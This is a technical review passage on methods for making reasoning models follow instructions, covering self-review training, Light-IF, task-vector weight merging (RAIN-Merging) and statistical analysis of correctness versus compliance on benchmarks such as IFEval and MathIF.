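Yakovleva and colleagues used their edit-based training to teach Qwen3-32B to check its own answers. An instruction tells the model to write a draft in its trace, review the draft against each requirement, and mark each one as a pass or a fail with specific evidence. If the draft fails any requirement, the model writes an improved one. During training, GPT-5.4 corrects faulty reviews, failed repairs, and the format of the procedure. GPT-5.4 also makes the final answer match the corrected draft exactly, which addresses the problem seen in DeepSeek-R1.

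Each of the 3,000 training prompts had one of three types of constraint: a limit on the number of words in capitals, a requirement to answer entirely in capitals, or a list of forbidden words. The untrained model never completed the procedure when asked to, while the trained model followed it in 92% of responses. The table gives the percentage of IFEval constraints satisfied, averaged over constraint types.

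| Constraint types | Constraints in prompt | Untrained | Trained, no review requested | Trained, review requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | One | 85 | 89 | 96 |
| Seen in training | Several | 81 | 85 | 85 |
| Unseen | One | 93 | 93 | 91 |
| Unseen | Several | 90 | 89 | 88 |

The clearest gain was 11 points (95% interval ±8), from 85% to 96%, on prompts with one constraint of a type seen in training. This result comes from a single training run. Scores on unseen types fell slightly, which could be due to chance.

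Over repeated runs on IFEval, the model's first draft broke a constraint 631 times. The model flagged and revised only 18% of these drafts, and 62% of the revisions succeeded. The share repaired was therefore

$$0.18 \times 0.62 \approx 0.11$$

or about 70 drafts out of 631. If every revision had succeeded but the model had still noticed only 18% of the failures, it would have repaired about 114. If it had noticed every failure and revised with the same success, it would have repaired about 391. Detection is the bottleneck, although the second estimate may be too high because the violations that the model misses are probably harder to fix.

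These rates do not fully explain the gain on familiar constraints. Asking for the review raised the score there from 89% to 96%, removing about 64% of the remaining failures. Even if the model had noticed every failure, a 62% success rate would have fixed slightly fewer than that. Its revisions may succeed more often on familiar constraints, or it may write better first drafts when it knows that a review will follow. The scores are also uncertain, so the true effect may be smaller.

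Difficulty detecting errors also limited the gains in a study of models without built-in reasoning. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, had Llama-3.3-70B rewrite each response five times and kept the version that satisfied the most instructions according to a judge. On prompts with ten instructions, the share satisfied rose from 66% to 70% when the same model acted as judge, and to 75% when a program did. The model had written better versions but often failed to pick them, as its judgements were right 73% of the time. A developer should therefore use a program instead of the model to check any constraint that a program can check.

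A model's own report of whether it fixed a mistake is not a reliable check either. In one of Yuan's experiments, Qwen2.5-7B received a list of its mistakes and had to report on each after revising. Of the 25 mistakes it reported as fixed, 18 were still there.

### Training the habit of checking

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Light-IF*, trained models to check their work without a special instruction. They noticed that reasoning models often restate the constraints and plan to verify them but never do, which they call lazy reasoning. In their example, the user wants a ten-sentence article in which the third word of the fourth sentence is "lights". Qwen3-32B plans to read through the article at the end, but stops reasoning without drafting the article. After training, the model drafts the fourth sentence in its trace, counts the words, finds that the third is wrong and rewrites the sentence.

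The training has three main stages:

1. **RL that rewards longer reasoning.** A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, earns a reward for satisfying constraints and an additional reward that depends on length. Previewing and self-checking emerge during this stage.
2. **SFT on selected examples.** The researchers collect responses that pass the program checks, discard those with short traces or awkward writing, and keep the 2,000 with the longest reasoning. For the main models, some examples come from DeepSeek-R1 and Doubao-1.6.
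3. **RL on harder prompts.** The model earns partial credit for each constraint and a bonus of 1 for satisfying them all. An added term in the training loss keeps its choice of words from becoming too predictable, so that it continues to try different approaches.

The length reward in the first stage does the opposite of a token limit. For a response of length *L*, a maximum length $L_{\max}$ and a constraint score $R_c$ of at least 0.2, it is

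$$R_{\text{length}} = R_c\left(1 - \cos\frac{\pi L}{L_{\max}}\right)$$

A response with a constraint score of 1 gets a reward of 0.29 at a quarter of the maximum length and 1.00 at half. A long response with a constraint score below 0.2 loses reward, and any response that reaches the maximum length gets −2, so the model cannot gain reward through padding alone.

The next table compares the trained models with the Qwen3 models they started from. The IFEval and IFBench columns give hard accuracy, and SuperCLUE is a Chinese test of exact compliance. All figures are percentages.

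| Model | IFEval | IFBench | SuperCLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 69.7 | 27.5 | 8.1 |
| Light-IF-1.7B | 85.6 | 37.1 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.4 | 36.4 | 23.4 |
| Light-IF-32B | 91.7 | 56.5 | 57.5 |

The 20-point gain on IFBench is the most convincing result, because IFBench's constraint types differ from those in training. The SuperCLUE result calls for more caution, because the training data includes prompts built from that benchmark's older test questions. Training the 32B model cost only about $2,800, but longer traces make every answer more expensive.

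It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from checking. Pyatkin and colleagues achieved a similar gain on IFBench just by rewarding the model for meeting constraints. In the 1.7B model, SFT on the selected examples alone raised IFEval from 69.7% to 78.4% and IFBench from 27.5% to 32.8%, but SuperCLUE fell from 8.1% to 6.5%. Wang, Wen and colleagues do not report how often the trained model finds a real violation in a draft, or how often it repairs the violations it finds.

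They did not measure whether reasoning accuracy fell either, as all four of their benchmarks test instruction following. Peng and colleagues saw only small changes in mathematics performance after RL on constraints alone, which is mildly reassuring, but their training did not reward longer traces. Yakovleva and colleagues also report no mathematics score for the model trained to review its drafts.

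More recent training recipes include self-checking as one part. *ImproveAnyTask* (2026), which describes an automated system for improving models, adds 8,000 self-checking examples for exact counts and word constraints to one round of training for IFEval. A program confirms that the answers in such targeted examples satisfy their constraints, but it does not assess the reasoning, so an example with a correct answer would pass even if its reasoning trace included a claim to have counted the words but no actual count.

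## Merging in the weights of an instruction-tuned model

Many reasoning models share a base model with an instruction-tuned model that follows instructions better. For example, DeepSeek trained R1-Distill-Llama-8B from Llama 3.1 8B, and Meta trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from the same base. The two have the same architecture, so every weight in one has a counterpart in the other, and a developer can combine them by arithmetic instead of training. *RAIN-Merging* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, February 2026) used this approach to improve instruction adherence in all five reasoning models tested, with no clear loss of reasoning accuracy, though the largest model gained less than one point in adherence.

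### Task vectors

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced the task vector, which is the difference between a tuned model's weights and those of its base:

$$\tau = \theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta_{\text{base}}, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \lambda\tau$$

Here $\theta$ is the list of weights in the model that receives the vector, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the vector is applied. If instruction tuning raised a weight from 0.50 to 0.53, its entry in the vector is +0.03. With $\lambda = 1$, a reasoning model whose corresponding weight is 0.48 would end up with 0.51. If the vector captures what the base model learned from instruction tuning, adding it might have the same effect on the reasoning model.

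This worked well for image classifiers. When Ilharco and colleagues added the vectors for two tasks to one model, it kept an average of 98.9% of the accuracy of two specialized models. With eight tasks, it kept 91.2%. The vectors for different tasks were nearly at right angles to each other, so adding one changed the model little in the direction of another.

Huang and colleagues found the same for reasoning and instruction tuning. They compared the 16 main directions of change in each module (a weight matrix or attention head), and the similarity was below 0.1 almost everywhere on a scale from 0 to 1. This is less informative than it sounds because two random sets of 16 directions would score about 0.06 in a space of 3,584 dimensions, the size of the 7B model's hidden states.

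Even task vectors that are orthogonal in weight space can interfere with each other's behaviour. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) proposes a stricter condition, weight disentanglement, under which each vector affects the model only on inputs from its own task. This condition is easier to meet for satellite photographs and traffic signs than for reasoning and instruction adherence, because a mathematics problem with a word limit requires both.

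The two 7B models in the main experiment don't quite share a base either. DeepSeek trained R1-Distill-Qwen-7B from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while the donor, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, comes from the general Qwen2.5-7B. Huang and colleagues chose this donor because the instruction-tuned mathematics model followed instructions no better than the reasoning model did.

### What plain addition breaks

An instruction-tuned model answers directly and has never learned to write the markers around a reasoning trace. When Huang and colleagues added its vector to R1-Distill-Qwen-7B at full strength, 6.4% of the outputs on IFEval (about 35 of 541) lacked the end-of-thinking marker. Without that marker, software cannot locate the start of the answer, so a check for a 30-word limit may count the whole trace. Plain addition still raised the IFEval score from 55.45% to 60.44%, but the gain might have been larger with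 the markers intact.

A weaker merge might also have kept them. Feng, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) faced a similar problem in *Leveraging Instruction Tuning and Merging for Reasoning Model Adaptation* after fine-tuning reasoning models on examples without reasoning traces. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, trained this way to summarize text, reasoned on only 0.8% of test prompts. The researchers then averaged the tuned and original weights, giving the tuned weights the largest share at which the model still reasoned on every calibration prompt. The merged model reasoned on 99.9% of test prompts but kept only a third of the gain in summary quality from fine-tuning.

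*The Thinking Spectrum* (2025), which merged direct-answer models with reasoning models, also found that the merging algorithm mattered less than the merging strength. Huang and colleagues report results for plain addition only at full strength, so it is unclear how much of the damage a smaller $\lambda$ would have avoided.

### Protecting the markers

RAIN-Merging first removes the part of the task vector that would change the model's behavior at the markers. Most of a model's weights are in matrices that multiply a hidden state $h$, the list of numbers that represents a token at a given layer. Adding $\Delta W$ to such a matrix changes its output by $\Delta W h$. If $\Delta W h$ is zero for the hidden states at the markers, the matrix's output there does not change.

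A projection finds the matrix closest to $\Delta W$ that meets this condition. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *M2A*, write it in a compact form:

$$\Delta W^{\perp} = \Delta W\,(I - QQ^{\top})$$

$I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector it multiplies unchanged, and $Q^{\top}$ is $Q$ with its rows and columns swapped. The columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span all the hidden states recorded at the markers.

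Suppose hidden states have only two dimensions, the state at the marker is $q = (0.6,\ 0.8)$, and one row of the task vector is $d = (2,\ 1)$. Plain addition would change the output at the marker by $d \cdot q = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2$. The projection subtracts the part of $d$ that points along $q$:

$$d^{\perp} = (2,\ 1) - 2 \times (0.6,\ 0.8) = (0.8,\ -0.6)$$

The change at the marker is now $0.8 \times 0.6 - 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0$. For a token whose hidden state is at right angles to the marker's, such as $(0.8,\ -0.6)$, the projection leaves the change at 1. For a token in between, such as $(1,\ 0)$, the change shrinks from 2 to 0.8.

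In the real model, Huang and colleagues record the hidden states at the markers in 150 mathematics, code and science examples. Each example has two markers, so the projection removes at most 300 of the 3,584 directions, and most of the vector can remain.

The protection is exact for each matrix separately, as long as its input stays the same. But attention at a marker also draws on the other tokens, and the merge changes what those tokens contribute. Huang and colleagues assume this effect away in their mathematical guarantee, so the measurements are better evidence. On held-out reasoning examples, the merged and original models' predictions around the markers diverged by 0.1224 with plain addition and 0.0065 with RAIN-Merging. Every IFEval output included the closing marker.

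### Scaling each module

The second stage decides how much of the projected vector each module receives. For every attention head *k*, Huang and colleagues measure two averages on 365 instruction-following examples. Alignment, $a_k$, is the attention that the instruction gets from the parts of the answer it governs. Leakage, $u_k$, is the attention it gets from the rest of the answer. The head's coefficient is

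$$\alpha_k = \text{clip}\left(\frac{a_k - \rho u_k}{1 + u_k},\ 0,\ 1\right)$$

where $\rho$ is 10, so leakage counts heavily against a head. Feed-forward modules, which process each token separately, get the average coefficient of the heads in their layer.

The merged model is then

$$\theta_{\star} = \theta_R + \lambda \bigoplus_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k\, \Delta_k^{\perp}$$

$\theta_R$ is the reasoning model's weights, *K* is the number of modules, and $\Delta_k^{\perp}$ is the projected part of the instruction-tuned model's vector for module *k*. The symbol $\bigoplus$ means that each scaled piece goes back to its own place in the model. $\lambda$ is the overall strength, which was 1.0 for the 7B model; at higher values, reasoning accuracy dropped sharply.

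Anyone who reimplements the method should check the coefficients against the released code. The tokens of an instruction share a total attention weight of at most one, so for a ten-token instruction neither $a_k$ nor $\alpha_k$ can exceed 0.1. But Huang and colleagues show coefficients at the upper limit of 1 in the earliest layers. Their derivation starts from coefficients of 1 and then drops this value. Keeping it would add 1 to the fraction, and every head with $a_k$ above $10u_k$ would reach the limit.

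### Results for the 7B model

The table compares RAIN-Merging with other methods on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The adherence average covers IFEval, ComplexBench and two other benchmarks. The reasoning and general average covers mathematics, graduate-level science (GPQA), code editing and open-ended writing. AIM-TIES had the best averages of the eight other merging methods.

| Model | IFEval | Adherence average | Reasoning and general average | Minutes |
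|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (donor) | 70.43 | 52.92 | 43.32 | – |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 55.45 | 44.12 | 51.03 | – |
| SFT on the calibration data | 62.48 | 45.08 | 49.51 | 120 |
| Plain addition | 60.44 | 45.96 | 49.59 | 1 |
| AIM-TIES | 62.78 | 47.02 | 53.10 | 19 |
| RAIN-Merging | 63.22 | 48.11 | 55.59 | 21 |

RAIN-Merging raised the adherence average by 3.99 points, and AIM-TIES achieved almost three quarters of that gain without protecting the markers. SFT is a weak baseline here because it made 20 passes over a few hundred examples, which risks overfitting. The study does not compare merging with RL on constraints.

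The 4.56-point rise in reasoning is surprising because the donor reasons much worse than the model it was added to, and part of the rise may be luck. The mathematics score, an equally weighted average of six tests, rose by 4.0 points, but 3.6 of those points come from seven more correct answers on three tests with 100 problems in total. The gain on GPQA, 20 more correct answers out of 198, is borderline statistically significant. But six of the eight other merging methods also produced models that scored above the original, and *The Thinking Spectrum* reports that merged models often beat their reasoning parent while using fewer tokens.

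Huang and colleagues' measurements suggest that merging makes the final answer match the trace more often. On GPQA, a judge model's rating of how well the answer followed from the trace rose from 3.76 to 4.26 out of 5 after merging. They suggest more broadly that better adherence improves the reasoning itself, but the judge rated the coherence of the traces almost the same before and after merging (3.53 and 3.56).

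In one example, the original model works out that option C is the forbidden one and then answers A. The merged model correctly answers C, but in its explanation it finds that the other three options break a parity rule, marks them as allowed anyway, and concludes that they satisfy the rule.

### Other sizes and other uses

The gains vary with size, mostly because the donors' lead does. The table shows adherence averages for the five pairs of models.

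| Reasoning model | Before | Donor | Merged | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 32.97 | 37.10 | 34.97 | 48% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 44.12 | 52.92 | 48.11 | 45% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 46.97 | 53.23 | 49.73 | 44% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 53.02 | 56.89 | 56.26 | 84% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 56.05 | 57.11 | 56.93 | 83% |

The 32B model gained only 0.88 points, which includes passing four more of the 541 IFEval prompts. It started barely a point behind its donor and closed most of that gap. A reasoning model that already follows instructions as well as the available donors has little to gain from this method.

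Wang, Zhou and colleagues used RAIN-Merging to add a reasoning model's vector to a coding agent built on Qwen3-8B, a use the method was not designed for. The agent kept its existing behaviour but solved 43.2% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software issues, compared with 44.0% before the merge. Plain addition reached 47.6%, and their own variant, which protects the points where the agent switches between thinking and acting, reached 51.2%. The RAIN-Merging result shows that a merge can protect existing behaviour so well that it adds little.

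### Calibration examples from a test set

Huang and colleagues set the coefficients using 365 examples from IFEval, which is also one of their four adherence tests. Up to two thirds of the test's 541 prompts were therefore used to build the model, so the model's IFEval score may overstate how well it follows instructions in general. The SFT baseline, which trained on many of the IFEval prompts, gained seven points on that test but scored lower than the original model on two of the other three.

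RAIN-Merging can memorize less, because the examples determine only the scaling coefficients. The projection alone, without scaling, gave an adherence average of 46.58, so about 60% of the gain did not depend on IFEval data. Huang and colleagues also recalculated the coefficients from 260 prompts in InfoBench, another of their tests. The IFEval score was then 62.92% instead of 63.22%, a difference of one or two prompts, which is good evidence that the overlap did not inflate the original score. However, the same switch lowered the reasoning and general average from 55.59 to 52.59, which is another reason not to rely on the size of that gain.

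Results on three newer benchmarks were less convincing. On IFBench, the score rose from 17.69% to 19.39%, a gain of about five prompts. On XIFBench, which covers six languages, it rose from 72.93% to 76.32%. The EIFBench scores equal the average of the other two for every model listed, so they are probably a copying error.

### Right and compliant at once

Most of these tests measure either adherence or correctness. Huang and colleagues also ran MathIF, whose prompts require both, and reported joint accuracy. All figures are percentages. The last column is the product of the first two, the joint accuracy we would expect if adherence and correctness were independent.

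| Model | Constraints met | Correctness | Joint accuracy | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 48.81 | 40.95 | 19.76 | 20.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 25.86 | 53.81 | 12.62 | 13.9 |
| RAIN-Merging | 35.10 | 54.76 | 20.48 | 19.2 |

Merging raised joint accuracy, the number of answers both correct and compliant, from 53 to 86 out of 420 prompts, far more than chance would explain. The number of correct answers rose by four, which is effectively no change, although a loss of a few points would be hard to detect at this sample size. The instruction-tuned model alone scored 83 on joint accuracy, so a user who needs both correctness and compliance would do about as well with that model and avoid generating a long reasoning trace.

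The last two columns also test Fu and colleagues' claim that models often sacrifice correctness for compliance, or the reverse. Their evidence was four models whose outputs met only one of these goals more often than both.

If a model did this on individual problems, it would break constraints more often on the problems it solved, and joint accuracy would fall below the expected figure. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is about five prompts below that figure, the merged model about five above, and the donor one below. Chance alone would typically produce differences of four or five prompts. There is therefore no clear sign of a sacrifice, though a mild one in the original model remains possible.

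The group sizes do not show one either. If adherence and correctness are independent, the group that is both correct and compliant can still be the smallest, as in the earlier example of R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and it always is when both rates are below 50%. The table extends that calculation to all four models.

| Model | Right and compliant | Only right | Only compliant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 9.0% | 23.2% | 18.9% |
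| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 5.4% | 26.2% | 11.7% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | 7.0% | 44.9% | 6.5% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 8.1% | 28.4% | 14.1% |

If correctness and compliance were independent, the group sizes would still fall in the order that Fu and colleagues observed in three of the models. In Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, which solved just over half the problems, independence would make the group that was both correct and compliant larger than the group that was only compliant, but only by about two prompts.

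Training can also make correct answers more compliant without reducing their number. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) compares two RL methods on MathIF with thinking off. On prompts with three constraints, both models solved 27.1% of the problems, but joint accuracy was 17.9% with one method and 14.3% with the other. About two thirds of the first model's correct answers met every constraint, compared with just over half of the second's.

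The independence check has a weakness, because problem difficulty affects both scores. Suppose half the prompts are easy, with 80% correct and 40% compliant, and half are hard, with 20% correct and 10% compliant. If correctness and compliance are independent within each half, joint accuracy is 32% on the easy prompts and 2% on the hard ones, or 17% overall. Multiplying the overall rates of 50% and 25% gives only 12.5%. A real trade-off between the two goals could therefore lower joint accuracy by 4.5 points, and the scores would still look independent. Repeating the check for each of MathIF's five problem sources would remove most of this effect.
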